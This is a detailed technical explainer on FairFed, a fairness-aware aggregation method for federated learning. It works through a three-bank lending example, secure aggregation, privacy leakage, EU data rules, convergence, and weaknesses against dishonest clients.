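This version multiplies each client's share of the records, n_k/n, by a factor between 0 and 1 that is smaller for larger gaps, then divides by the sum of the results. It starts again from n_k/n in every round, so adjustments don't accumulate, and no weight can reach zero or become negative. In the bank example with β = 1, it gives weights of 0.596, 0.310 and 0.094. Bank 3 loses about 6% of its weight, compared with 53% under the published rule, and Bank 1 loses a little instead of gaining.

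The same β therefore has quite a different effect in the two versions. The preprint lists fairness budgets of 1, 20 and 50. With the published rule, a budget of 20 would subtract 1.07 from Bank 3's weight of 0.10 in one round, while the exponential rule would reduce the weight to 0.023. The larger values were presumably left over from the exponential version. The main results in the AAAI paper use β = 1. In a separate experiment on Adult, Ezzeldin and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 5 and found that a larger β brought EOD closer to zero and reduced accuracy.

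### Why a client near the global value gains weight

The argument for giving more influence to clients with a typical level of unfairness depends on step 6, in which the clients try to correct the model locally. Ezzeldin and colleagues justify the rule by intuition, whereas q-FFL and agnostic federated learning start from an objective that the server minimizes. The intuition is that some clients' local measurements of the model's fairness are closer to the global value than others, and the server should rely more on local debiasing at those clients. Ezzeldin told Cohen that a bank near the global value gets a higher weight because "the debiasing that they did is actually in line with the global view."

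Across all banks in the example, women who would repay are 13 percentage points less likely than men to get a loan. The gap in Bank 2's own records is 10 points, so a correction based on those records should push the model in the right direction for the whole federation, and by roughly the right amount. Bank 3's records show no gap, so a correction based on them would have no gap to reduce, and a copy of the model trained there may undo part of what the other banks achieve.

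The rule would lower a bank's weight even more if women did better than men there. The gap uses signed values, so a bank with an EOD of +0.13 would have a gap of 0.26, and its own debiasing would be likely to favor men. Ezzeldin and colleagues give the example of a credit union in a black-majority city such as Detroit. African Americans are a minority nationally but make up most of this client's customers, so local debiasing there can be counterproductive for the global model.

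The argument has a weakness, because the gap describes the model a client receives, while the reasoning concerns the correction the client is about to make. For some local methods, the two are only weakly related. Reweighting, for example, uses only counts from the client's records, which do not change when the model's EOD does. If groups and outcomes happen to be independent in a client's data, the client applies no correction, but it can still have a small gap and gain weight.

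### What local debiasing contributes

If no client corrects for unfairness, the server can only shift weight among model copies trained solely for accuracy. Ezzeldin and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment on the Adult dataset, where some clients used local reweighting and the rest trained normally but still reported their measurements. As more clients debiased, fairness improved, while accuracy fell from 0.830 with a fifth of clients debiasing to 0.825 with all of them. FairFed beat FedAvg with local reweighting once 40% of clients debiased, but needed more than 60% to also beat global reweighting, in which the server calculates the record weights from all clients' counts. The researchers conclude that fairness-aware aggregation is not sufficient by itself.

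The choice of local method can matter more than the server's weights. Besides reweighting, the AAAI paper combines FairFed with FairBatch, which changes how often each group appears in the training batches, and with fair linear representations (FairRep), which transforms the input data before training to remove information about the group.

On Adult with α = 10, where the clients are fairly similar, Ezzeldin and colleagues report an EOD of −0.179 for plain FedAvg. With the same server rule each time, FairFed reached −0.005 with FairBatch and 0.016 with reweighting, but −0.174 with FairRep, which is almost no improvement. With α = 0.1, all three combinations came within 0.023 of zero.

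The rule uses only the local and global metrics, so each client can choose its own debiasing method without telling the server. Ezzeldin and colleagues see this as one of the main advantages of addressing fairness at the server. A client may have too little computing power for one method, or too few records from one group for another. It may be unable to debias at all, for example if its data arrive as a stream and it never has the full dataset to count.

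Ezzeldin and colleagues tested a mixture of debiasing methods on Adult with five clients. Three, four or all five clients used reweighting, and the rest used fair class balancing, which does not need the sensitive attribute. They report that FairFed was still fairer than the best baseline, and that accuracy fell by at most 2.5%. The results were also much better than when the remaining clients did no debiasing. This supports the claim that FairFed works with mixed methods, although the test covered only two methods on one dataset. They leave a fuller study of mixed methods to future work.

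### Adding an accuracy gap

Ezzeldin and colleagues also propose a variant that aims for similar accuracy at every client as well as for group fairness. Their reason is practical: a client is less likely to cooperate if the shared model works badly on its own data. The variant changes only the definition of the gap:

Δ_k = η |F_global − F_k| + (1 − η) |Acc_k − Acc_global|.

The mixing parameter η lies between 0 and 1. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary FairFed, and setting η = 0 makes the weights depend only on accuracy. The update and the division by the sum do not change, and a client without a local EOD still uses only its accuracy gap.

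Suppose the model's accuracy is 0.85 at Bank 1, 0.80 at Bank 2 and 0.70 at Bank 3, which makes 0.82 over all records. The accuracy gaps are then 0.03, 0.02 and 0.12. With a mixing parameter of 0.2, the combined gaps are 0.038, 0.022 and 0.122, and with β = 1 the weights become 0.623, 0.339 and 0.039. Bank 3, where the model is least accurate, loses even more weight than it does under ordinary FairFed. q-FFL does the opposite, giving more influence to clients with a high loss. The variant lowers the weight of any client whose accuracy is far above or below the global figure, so it cannot directly help a client for which the model performs badly.

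Accuracy nevertheless varied less between clients in the experiments. Ezzeldin and colleagues measured this variation by the standard deviation of accuracy across clients, called "spread" in the table below, where lower is better. The figures are averages over 20 runs from an earlier version of the paper, so FedAvg's values differ slightly from those in the AAAI version.

| Method | Adult, α = 0.1: EOD | Spread | Adult, α = 0.5: EOD | Spread | COMPAS, α = 0.5: EOD | Spread |
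|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.184 | 0.082 | −0.177 | 0.067 | −0.087 | 0.046 |
| FedAvg, local reweighting | −0.070 | 0.085 | −0.018 | 0.070 | −0.086 | 0.045 |
| FairFed, mixing parameter 1 | −0.002 | 0.064 | 0.009 | 0.055 | −0.085 | 0.043 |
| FairFed, mixing parameter 0.2 | −0.058 | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.052 | −0.085 | 0.031 |

On Adult, most of the reduction in spread came from ordinary FairFed, which uses accuracy only when a local EOD is missing. Lowering the mixing parameter to 0.2 reduced the spread by only another 0.002 or 0.003. At α = 0.1, it also moved EOD from almost zero to −0.058, not much better than local reweighting achieved under FedAvg. EOD did not worsen like this at α = 0.5. Lowering the parameter did not change overall accuracy, which was 0.829 at α = 0.1 and 0.828 at α = 0.5.

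Using the accuracy gap helped more on COMPAS, where ordinary FairFed hardly changed the spread and the variant cut it by about a third at α = 0.5. EOD did not get worse, but no method in the comparison improved it much on this dataset. When clients were nearly identical (α = 5,000), the spread was at most 0.01 on both datasets even with FedAvg, so there was little to correct.

The accuracy-gap variant gave mixed results on two datasets with natural divisions. In a study of hospital nursing staff, with three occupational groups as clients and a model that predicted daily stress, the variant had an EOD of −0.013, close to ordinary FairFed's 0.004 and far better than FedAvg's −0.199. On census income data, with 50 states and Puerto Rico as clients, the variant with a mixing parameter of 0.2 had an EOD of −0.074, compared with −0.050 for ordinary FairFed and −0.062 for FedAvg. On these data,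 the variant was less fair between racial groups than FedAvg and less accurate overall (0.793 against 0.800).

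## Computing the fairness gap without seeing client data

In the bank example, every bank's gap depends on the global EOD of −0.13. No bank can calculate this value from its own records, because it depends on how many men and women the model approves at all three banks. FairFed splits the global EOD into one term per bank and uses secure aggregation, so the server learns only the total.

### Secure aggregation

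Suppose the server needs the number of women in the federation who would repay a loan. The banks have 500, 300 and 200 of them and do not want to reveal these counts. Each pair of banks first agrees on a secret random number: 742 for Banks 1 and 2, 318 for Banks 1 and 3, and 905 for Banks 2 and 3. Within each pair, the lower-numbered bank adds the secret to its count and the other bank subtracts it:

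- Bank 1 sends 500 + 742 + 318 = 1,560
- Bank 2 sends 300 − 742 + 905 = 463
- Bank 3 sends 200 − 318 − 905 = −1,023

The server adds up the three messages and gets 1,000, because each secret is added once and subtracted once. Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large number and draw the secrets from the whole range, so every possible message is equally likely whatever the bank's count is. Modulo 10,000, Bank 3 would send 8,977, and the messages would add up to 11,000, which reduces to 1,000.

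The banks can add up their trained models in the same way, with a fresh secret for every parameter. The server cannot read any individual model, so it cannot apply the aggregation weights itself, and each bank must multiply its model by its own weight before masking it. Ezzeldin and colleagues use mutual information to state the guarantee that, given the sum, the messages reveal nothing more about the individual models.

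### Splitting the global EOD into one term per client

Let t_ak be the model's true positive rate for group a at client k, and let C=k mean that a record belongs to client k. The group's true positive rate over the whole federation is an average of these local rates, in which each client counts according to its share of the group's positives:

Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=1) = Σ_k Pr(C=k | A=a, Y=1) × t_ak.

A client does not know its share of the group's positives, but Bayes' rule gives it as

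Pr(C=k | A=a, Y=1) = (n_k/n) × Pr(A=a, Y=1 | C=k) / Pr(A=a, Y=1).

Here Pr(A=a, Y=1 | C=k) is the proportion of the client's own records that are positives from group a, which it can count. The denominator is the same proportion over all records. Subtracting the rate for group A=1 from the rate for group A=0 gives EOD = Σ_k m_k, where

m_k = (n_k/n) × [t_0k × Pr(A=0, Y=1 | C=k) / Pr(A=0, Y=1) − t_1k × Pr(A=1, Y=1 | C=k) / Pr(A=1, Y=1)].

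Besides the total number of records n, a client needs only two numbers from outside, Pr(A=0, Y=1) and Pr(A=1, Y=1). They don't depend on the model, so collecting them once is enough. For the banks they are 0.10 and 0.15.

m_k is the number of correctly approved women in client k's records divided by the number of women in the whole federation who would repay, minus the same fraction for men.

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Sum |
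|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 300/1,000 = 0.300 | 210/1,000 = 0.210 | 160/1,000 = 0.160 | 0.670 |
| Men | 800/1,500 = 0.533 | 320/1,500 = 0.213 | 80/1,500 = 0.053 | 0.800 |
| m_k | −0.233 | −0.003 | 0.107 | −0.130 |

The sum is exactly the global EOD, whereas the record-weighted average of the local EODs was −0.15. A single m_k does not measure the gap within that bank. Bank 3's term is positive even though its EOD is 0, because it has 20% of the women who would repay but only 7% of the men who would.

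For SPD, the condition Y=1 drops out and the two outside numbers are Pr(A=0) and Pr(A=1):

m_k = (n_k/n) × [Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=0, C=k) × Pr(A=0 | C=k) / Pr(A=0) − Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=1, C=k) × Pr(A=1 | C=k) / Pr(A=1)].

The appendix of the AAAI paper has Pr(Y=1 | C=k) in the second term where Pr(A=1 | C=k) belongs. The preprint has the correct formula. Copying the error into code can give the wrong SPD. For the college with two departments, a model that reproduces the past acceptance rates has an SPD of −0.48, but the misprinted formula gives −0.42.

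### What a round reveals

Every value that a client sends in FairFed passes through secure aggregation:

| When | Each client sends, masked | The server learns and sends back |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before training | Its positives from each group, as a share of all records | Pr(A=0, Y=1) and Pr(A=1, Y=1) |
| Every round | m_k and (n_k/n) × Acc_k | Global EOD and global accuracy |
| Every round | Δ_k/K | Average gap |
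| Every round | Its trained model times its weight, and the weight | Next global model |

FedAvg with secure aggregation also needs the last step, summing the weighted models, but it uses record counts as the weights. FairFed therefore adds only three numbers per client per round, a tiny amount compared with the model. The delay may matter more, since each round needs three secure aggregations instead of one, and a client must wait for two replies before sending its model.

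The server never learns a bank's EOD, gap or weight. It also has no way to check them, because each client calculates its own.

Secure aggregation does not limit what someone can work out from the totals. Suppose Banks 1 and 2 pool what they know in order to learn about Bank 3. Subtracting their own counts from the federation's totals shows them that Bank 3 has 200 women and 100 men who would repay. Subtracting their own terms from the global EOD gives m_3 = 0.107. Three times the average gap, minus their own two gaps, gives Bank 3's gap of 0.13, so its EOD must be either 0 or −0.26. They then have two equations for Bank 3's two true positive rates, t_0 for women and t_1 for men:

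- 0.200 × t_0 − 0.067 × t_1 = 0.107
- t_0 − t_1 = 0 or −0.26

An EOD of −0.26 would require a true positive rate above 1 for men, which is impossible, so both rates are 0.80. The two banks now know exactly how the model performs for each group at Bank 3. In a federation of two clients, either one could do this alone, but with dozens of clients, all but one would have to collude.

### Methods that disclose more

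Ezzeldin and colleagues present FairFed's limited disclosure as an advantage over earlier methods for group fairness in federated learning. In those methods, each client tells the server how well the model performs on each of its groups. In FedFB, for example, the server uses these results to set how much each group counts in local training. A bank in Bank 3's position would tell the server that, among its applicants who would repay, the model approves 160 of 200 women and 80 of 100 men.

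*Fairis* falls in between because its server receives each client's absolute EOD, which would be 0.20 for Bank 1, but not the two rates used to calculate it.

Part of this difference comes from implementation. If a method needs only totals for each group, clients can send those through secure aggregation too. The server would then learn that, among applicants who would repay, the model approves 67% of women and 80% of men. This is slightly more information than FairFed's difference of −0.13, but it doesn't reveal anything about any one bank. *Fairis* could not hide everything as easily, because its server also shrinks oversized model updates and must see each update separately to do so.

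### Adding noise or encrypted computation

Differential privacy limits what the totals themselves reveal. It adds random noise so that including or leaving out any one person's record can change the probability of any result only slightly. The parameter ε limits the size of this change, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

A rough calculation shows how much this would affect FairFed. If the two population statistics are public, one woman's record can change the banks' global EOD by at most 1/1,000, so Laplace noise (a standard choice) with a scale of 0.001/ε is enough for a single release. Splitting a total ε of 1 evenly over 20 rounds leaves 0.05 per round, which gives the noise a scale of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.028. That is about as large as Bank 2's gap of 0.03, and the average gap would need noise as well. With ten times as many records, the noise would be a tenth as large.

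Salazar and colleagues list several methods that combine fair federated learning with privacy protection. In Padala and colleagues' method, each client trains a model with a fairness penalty, then trains a second model to imitate the first model's predictions under differential privacy. PrivFairFL-Post, by Pentyala and colleagues, is applied after training. Clients send encrypted predictions and group data to several servers, which compute on them jointly without decrypting them. The servers build noisy curves of the true and false positive rates for each group, choose a fair decision threshold for each group, and return the thresholds to the clients.

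The published FairFed algorithm uses only secure aggregation, although the survey also credits it with differential privacy. The FairFed paper's global reweighting baseline comes from Abay and colleagues, who designed it to collect noisy counts from the clients for differential privacy. Ezzeldin and colleagues left out the noise to compare FairFed with the best that global reweighting could achieve, so their results for this baseline do not include the effect of the noise on performance.

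### Clients with few or no positives from one group

A client with no positives from one group falls back on the accuracy gap, but it still contributes to the global EOD. For example, if Bank 3 had no men who would repay, its term would be 160/1,000. In that case the general formula would multiply an undefined rate by a share of zero, so an implementation should work from counts.

The accuracy gap can reflect something unrelated to group fairness. In the Adult experiment with two all-female and three all-male clients, one published split has 36 high earners among the 4,696 men at one client and 2,888 among the 4,529 at another. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right for 99% of the records at the first and 36% at the second, compared with 76% overall. The resulting gaps of 0.23 and 0.40 would come entirely from the share of high earners at each client.

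Even so, Ezzeldin and colleagues found that FairFed improved EOD by 27% over FedAvg in this experiment, compared with 15% for global reweighting. Local reweighting has no effect at clients with a single group, so the improvement must have come from shifting weight according to accuracy. With the constant model above, both female clients would gain weight, which may be roughly what happened. The rule doesn't guarantee a shift in that direction with other data.

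A more common problem is a local EOD that exists but rests on few people. If a client has P_0 positives from group A=0 and P_1 from group A=1, with true positive rates t_0 and t_1, the standard error of its EOD is

√[t_0(1 − t_0)/P_0 + t_1(1 − t_1)/P_1].

The standard error is √(0.16/200 + 0.16/100) = 0.049 for Bank 3 and 0.025 for Bank 1. Bank 3's EOD of 0 is therefore uncertain by about 0.10, or two standard errors, in either direction.

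Some clients in the paper's data are far smaller. One client in the Adult split with α = 0.1 has 43 people from group A=0 and 392 from group A=1. If a quarter of each group has a high income and the model identifies half of them, the standard error of the local EOD is 0.16, and chance alone would typically move the EOD by about 0.13. This client starts with a weight of 0.012. With β = 1, a gap only 0.012 above the average would reduce that weight to zero in one round.

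The error does not average out over time either, because the client measures every global model on the same records. The client also trains on those records, so a model that overfits them may look fairer than it is.

Large clients can have the same problem when one group is almost absent. In the COMPAS split, one client has 3,286 people from one group and a single person from the other, and it holds two thirds of all records. If that single person has a positive label and the true positive rate for the large group is 0.60, the client's EOD is −0.40 when the model classifies the person correctly and 0.60 when it doesn't. If the person has a negative label, FairFed uses accuracy instead. FairFed sets no minimum number of people for using a local EOD.

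Ezzeldin and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect when they divided the Adult dataset among ten clients instead of five. FairFed generally did worse with ten. They suggest that smaller datasets make the clients' statistics noisier, so clients that are really alike report different gaps and get different weights.

### Rounds with missing clients

The two population statistics describe the whole federation, so the terms add up to an EOD only if every client sends its term. If Bank 1 misses a round, the other two terms add up to 0.103, which wrongly suggests that women do better than men. Among the people in Banks 2 and 3's records who would repay, the model approves 74% of women and 80% of men, an EOD of −0.06.

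The server could collect the statistics again for whichever clients take part, but this would weaken privacy. If the total number of women who would repay is 1,000 when all three banks take part and 800 when Bank 3 is absent, anyone who sees both totals knows that Bank 3 has 200. If a client drops out halfway through a secure aggregation, the secrets it shared with the others no longer cancel. Practical protocols let the remaining clients reconstruct what the server needs to remove those secrets.

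Salazar and colleagues also warn that, with any method, the model will reflect people from a protected group less if clients with many of them often miss rounds. All this makes FairFed better suited to a small number of hospitals or banks, which can take part every round, than to phones. Most phones would also have too few records to calculate an EOD.

### Holding the sensitive attribute under EU law

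Every client in FairFed needs the sensitive attribute for its records, even if it does no local debiasing. A bank that has never recorded its customers' race cannot calculate its term in the global EOD, which would then cover only the other banks' customers.

In the European Union, the rules depend on the attribute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an annotated copy of the law, includes racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs and health data, but not sex, which is still personal data under the ordinary GDPR rules.

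Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. This helps federations in which a hospital or bank uses a model that someone else develops. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias. Organizations can already rely on Article 4a, although the high-risk requirements will apply only from December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

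Under these conditions, an organization must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, could not serve the same purpose. It must limit re-use, control and document access, use safeguards such as pseudonymization, and record why the processing was necessary. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties."

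That last condition would make it hard for several banks to pool customers' race in one database, and it favors methods like FairFed, in which the attribute stays with the client. It does not settle every case, because the article does not mention secure aggregation, and a masked total over thousands of people is very different from a count that describes one identifiable person. PrivFairFL-Post may be harder to reconcile with the condition because it sends encrypted group data to outside servers. FairFed also needs the attribute in every round, so a client could not delete it before training ends, and would have to keep it longer or collect it again to check the finished model later.

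## What the weighting rule rewards and where it breaks

FairFed's gap measures how much the model's behavior at one client differs from its behavior across the federation, not how fair the model is at that client. Bank 3 therefore lost weight in the first round of the bank example even though its EOD was 0.

A client where the model is perfectly fair has a gap of |F_global|, the size of the global disparity. It loses weight whenever this exceeds the average gap, which tends to happen when most clients have a similar disparity and the fair one is an exception. Bank 3's gap was 0.13, and the average was 0.077.

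The overall level of disparity has no effect on the weights. Suppose the model's approval rate for women who would repay rose by 13 percentage points at every bank, to 73%, 83% and 93%. The local EODs would become −0.07, 0.03 and 0.13, and the global EOD would be 0. The gap between each local EOD and the global EOD would stay the same, and so would every weight. Lowering Bank 3's weight makes sense in this case, because the model favors women there by 13 points. In the original federation, the rule lowers Bank 3's weight just as much, although it is the only bank where the model treats women and men alike. The rule makes most sense when the model is already nearly fair, because each gap approaches the client's own disparity as the global EOD approaches zero.

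Whether lowering Bank 3's weight is a mistake depends on why the model does well there. Two thirds of Bank 3's applicants who would repay are women, compared with one third at Bank 1, so a copy trained at Bank 3 may be better at recognizing women who repay. But the women at Bank 3 may instead be easy cases, for example because they have long credit histories, and a copy trained there would then do little for women elsewhere. The gap is 0.13 under either explanation, so it can't show which one is right.

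### The second round

If the gaps are the same in the second round and β is still 1, Bank 3's weight falls by 0.0533 again, from 0.0467 to −0.0067. If the server sets this weight to zero and divides the other two by their sum, Bank 3 drops out of the average. The table shows the same calculation continued for 20 rounds with unchanged gaps.

| Weights | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
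| Start (share of records) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Round 1 | 0.607 | 0.347 | 0.047 |
| Round 2 | 0.609 | 0.391 | 0 |
| Round 5 | 0.539 | 0.461 | 0 |
| Round 10 | 0.445 | 0.555 | 0 |
| Round 20 | 0.315 | 0.685 | 0 |

From round 2 on, Bank 3's records have no influence on the model, although they include a fifth of all the women in the federation who would repay. Bank 1 also starts to lose weight, even though its gap is still below the average. Each round, the formula subtracts 0.053 from Bank 3's weight and shares that amount between the other two banks. Bank 3's weight is already zero and can't fall further, so the weights add up to 1.053, and dividing by this total reduces Bank 1's weight by more than it gained. By round 20, Bank 2 has 68% of the weight, although it holds 30% of the records. If the gaps never changed, the weights would settle at 0.125 for Bank 1 and 0.875 for Bank 2,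 regardless of the two banks' sizes.

In real training, the gaps change because the clients measure them on a new model every round. This could slow or reverse the drift, but the formula doesn't guarantee either.

In the published algorithm, a client whose weight falls to zero can regain influence. Bank 3 still measures every global model, and its weight would rise again as soon as its gap fell below the average, though that would depend entirely on how the other banks' training changed the model. *Fairis* overstates the problem when it says such a client has no path back because it cannot influence later rounds. Returning is harder if an implementation stores the negative weight and uses zero only when aggregating. After 20 rounds with the same gaps, Bank 3's stored weight would be −0.97.

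### Corrections that add up

The formula has no term that moves a weight back towards the client's share of the records, so a small client whose gap stays large soon loses all its weight. With β = 1 and a gap 0.02 above the average in every round, a weight of 0.20 falls to zero in ten rounds and a weight of 0.05 in fewer than three.

Weights can also change by chance. If a client's gap differs from the average by about 0.02 each round, in a random direction, its weight typically moves by about 0.02 × √20 ≈ 0.09 over 20 rounds, which is almost all of Bank 3's starting weight.

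The effect of β depends on the number of rounds. If the gaps stay the same, ten rounds with β = 1 move the weights as far as 100 rounds with β = 0.1. Ezzeldin and colleagues trained for 20 rounds on Adult and 10 on COMPAS. Training neural networks on very uneven data sometimes takes several hundred rounds, and a federation that needs that many could not safely copy their β.

*Geometric Fairness-Aware Routing for Federated Edge Networks* (2026) avoids the problem by recalculating the weights from the record counts in every round. Client i's weight is proportional to (1 − ρ_i) n_i, where ρ_i is that client's inequality score, with a maximum below 1. The paper proves that these weights are never negative, add up to 1 and stay within a fixed distance of FedAvg's. If the maximum score is 0.5, no client's weight can fall below half its share of the records or rise above twice that share. The exponential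 formula in FairFed's early draft had similar protection because it also started from n_k/n each round, but the published version does not.

### When all the gaps are equal

FairFed leaves the weights unchanged when all clients have equal gaps, even if the global disparity is very large. In the federation where Client 1 accepts everyone and Client 2 rejects everyone, the global EOD is −0.98, but both gaps are 0.98, so both corrections are zero.

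*Fairis* describes this as a disparity that no rule based on local scores can detect, FairFed included. One of the researchers verified such a case in the proof assistant Lean, with a pooled EOD of 49/50. The claim is correct if the global score is a weighted average of the local scores, as *Fairis* assumes, because both gaps would then be zero. The published FairFed calculates the pooled value, so it detects this disparity but does not act on it. Detection still helps anyone monitoring the global EOD during training, since they could stop and choose another method.

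A milder form of the problem occurs when similar clients share the same bias. Ezzeldin and colleagues acknowledge that FairFed gives no significant gain when clients' data are nearly alike. Any improvement must then come from local debiasing.

Equal gaps can also result from overfitting. *Fairis* tested FairFed on German Credit, which has only 1,000 loan applicants. Each client's model fitted its few training records perfectly, so every local score was close to zero, and FairFed gave the same results as FedAvg at both β = 0 and β = 1. The published algorithm may be less affected because clients score the global model rather than their own copies, although they still use their training records. Holding some records back from training would give a less biased score, but a small client has few to spare.

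### No objective and no proof of convergence

A training method converges if the model settles as the rounds go on, ideally at the minimum of a stated objective function. Ezzeldin and colleagues state no such function for FairFed and do not prove that the model, the aggregation weights or the global EOD will settle.

If the gaps are held fixed, FairFed's correction is the steepest way to lower the weighted average gap, Σ_k ω_k Δ_k, while keeping the sum of the weights at 1. It changes each weight in proportion to −(Δ_k − Δ̄). In the bank example, the weighted average gap is 0.064 with FedAvg's weights and 0.059 after FairFed's first round. Its lowest possible value is 0.03, with all the weight on Bank 2.

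FairFed alternates between two steps with different aims. The server shifts weight towards the clients with the smallest gaps, and the clients update the model to lower their own training losses. Neither step directly lowers the global EOD. Agnostic federated learning also alternates between updating the weights and updating the model, but both steps act on the weighted loss, which the weight update raises and the model update lowers. FairFed has no such shared function, so the standard convergence arguments do not apply to it.

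If every client is still taking part, the weights stop changing only when all the gaps are equal. The gaps can be equal at a global EOD of 0, but also at −0.98.

Wang and colleagues, who proved the results on fair clients and unfair federations, instead start from an objective, adding a penalty for global unfairness to the training loss. They show that ordinary averaging gives the correct gradient for the overall objective if each client trains on a suitably modified loss, which depends on summary statistics from the whole federation. The fairness correction then happens in the clients' training, and the server's weights do not have to change.

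Proving that FairFed converges would be difficult, because averaging can lead to the wrong model even when the weights are fixed. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that when clients make different numbers of local updates, the averaged model settles at the minimum of the wrong function. A client's pull on the global model is roughly its weight multiplied by its number of updates. With five local epochs and batches of 50, the three banks make 600, 300 and 100 updates per round. Under FedAvg, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but their shares of the total pull are about 78%, 20% and 2%. With FairFed's first-round weights at β = 1, the shares are 77%, 22% and 1%. The 2020 paper proposes a remedy, FedNova, which normalizes the clients' updates before averaging them, a step that FairFed lacks.

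FairFed's weights also change from round to round. *Balancing Client Participation in Federated Learning Using AoI* (2025) analyzes FedAvg when the server selects some clients more often than others, and finds that convergence depends on the statistical properties of the aggregation weights. In FairFed, these properties are not known in advance, because the weights and the model affect each other. The same is true in *Fairis*, but its weights are always positive, so each new global model is a true average of the clients' copies. The paper expects convergence similar to FedAvg's but leaves the proof as an open question.

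Yu and colleagues list FairFed among the methods without a theoretical guarantee. In their own method, EquFL, the server adds its own corrective update to the clients' average. They prove that EquFL converges to FedAvg's optimal model and has a lower fairness loss than FedAvg in any given round. But a method that ends at the same model as FedAvg also ends with the same disparity. A convergence proof for FairFed would be useful, but it would not show that the result is fair.

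Yu and colleagues also criticize FairFed for working with only one way of merging models and only certain metrics. The first point is largely right, since FairFed adjusts weights, and some merging methods, such as an ordinary median of the clients' updates, have no weights to adjust. The second is less serious. To track how often positive predictions are correct in each group, clients would need the federation's total number of positive predictions per group. That total changes every round, so FairFed would need one more secure sum per round. *FedFACT* (2025), which does have theoretical guarantees, excludes that metric.

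### Five objections and how far they hold

*Fairis* lists five structural limitations of FairFed:

1. No client has a guarantee that the model will become fairer on its own records.
2. Averaging can undo the effect of local debiasing.
3. A client can lose all its weight, and the model then loses the people it serves.
4. A biased client with a small gap can gain weight over a fairer client with a large one.
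5. A dishonest client can keep its weight by matching the global score.

FairFed does not guarantee fairness for individual clients because its goal is global fairness. Local and global fairness can conflict, so no aggregation rule can always deliver both. *FedFACT* limits both kinds of disparity, but its analysis shows that estimating global fairness requires enough records overall, whereas estimating local fairness requires enough at each client. At Bank 3, where the EOD is uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction, a guarantee of local fairness would mean little. The guarantees in *Fairis* limit a biased client's influence but do not cover the other clients' fairness.

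The point about local debiasing applies to every method that averages separately corrected models, including *Fairis*. FairFed partly addresses it by giving more weight to clients with a typical disparity, but how well this works depends on how many clients debias. The *Fairis* paper acknowledges that its own rule has the same dependence and cannot replace local debiasing.

Lost weight is the easiest of the five to repair. A smaller β delays the loss, and a minimum weight prevents it. Setting each client's minimum at half its share of the records would keep Bank 3 at 0.05 or above, before the server rescales the weights. The minimum must be high enough to matter, because *Fairis* guarantees every client a positive weight, but in one of its tests that weight was 0.005, and the paper concedes that such a client contributes little to any single round.

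The bank example, in which Bank 1 gains and Bank 3 loses, illustrates the fourth objection. *Fairis* avoids this problem by scoring each client on its own disparity, without reference to a global value, but it can still give a manipulated client extra weight. In a test on Adult with three clients, the researchers deliberately made one client mildly unfair. The two honest clients were already so unfair that the manipulated one looked better than average, and *Fairis* gave it slightly more than an equal share (0.343 compared with 0.333). The paper presents this as a trade-off. A rule that compares clients with the population adapts when the whole population is unfair, but a dishonest client can exploit that adaptation. The paper also accepts that weighting by relative gaps is reasonable when all clients are honest.

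### Dishonest and unreliable clients

FairFed's weights depend entirely on what the clients measure and report. A client whose EOD matches the global value has a gap of zero, so it gains β times the average gap in every round, however large its own disparity is. A dishonest client can keep or gain weight this way while its model treats groups unequally. *Fairis* proves this for the basic update rule when the average gap is above zero.

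In a calculation with three clients of equal size, where the two honest ones have disparities of 0.10 and 0.85, the third client holds all of the weight after four rounds. The honest clients' disparities are so far apart that both have large gaps, and the weight they lose goes to the third client, whose value lies between theirs. An honest client with a value in the middle would gain in much the same way.

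But *Fairis* also finds a limit on the harm. A client that matches the global score can keep no more disparity than the honest clients already have on average, weighted by their numbers of records. If all the honest clients are perfectly fair, the dishonest one can match the global score only by becoming fair itself. The researchers tested this with three clients on three datasets:

- On German Credit, where the honest clients' scores were zero, the dishonest client did match the global score. Its weight rose from 0.342 to 0.349, but it kept only 21% of the disparity it could otherwise have reached.
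- On Taiwan Credit and Adult, where the honest clients were themselves unfair, it kept 65% and 59% of its disparity. It did not manage to match the global score within 16 rounds, and FairFed did not reward it.

The paper concludes that the weakness is real but self-limiting. This conclusion depends on treating the global score as an average of the clients' scores. FairFed uses the pooled EOD, which can be far from zero even when every honest client's EOD is zero, so the limit does not hold in general. The conclusion holds best when clients are similar, because the pooled value and the average are then nearly equal.

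A client that is as unfair as possible is different because its gap is usually large. In the *Fairis* tests, switching from FedAvg to FairFed with β = 1 cut such a client's average weight from 0.210 to exactly zero on Taiwan Credit and from 0.303 to 0.180 on Adult, but only from 0.395 to 0.380 on German Credit. *Fairis* counts the zero as a failure because FairFed excluded a client completely. However, the excluded client was the one causing the harm, so the result is a weak example of a minority being shut out of the model.

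*Fairis* cites less favorable evidence from Kasyap and colleagues, whose experiments on Adult found that a single malicious client raised FairFed's disparity by 16.7% when records were divided at random and by 46.4% when they were divided by attribute. In the same study, disparity under attack reached 0.442 with FairFed and 0.049 with FairTrade, a method that searches for good compromises between fairness and accuracy.

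These tests assume that clients report their scores truthfully and manipulate only their training. FairFed is more exposed to false reports than *Fairis*, because secure aggregation hides each client's gap and weight from the server. FedAvg with secure aggregation has part of the same problem, since each client multiplies its model by its own record count. *Fairis* points out that checking a sender's identity does not help, because a known client can still send a false score. The paper suggests cryptographic proofs that clients computed their scores correctly, or spot checks that recalculate some of the scores, but both remedies are still in development.

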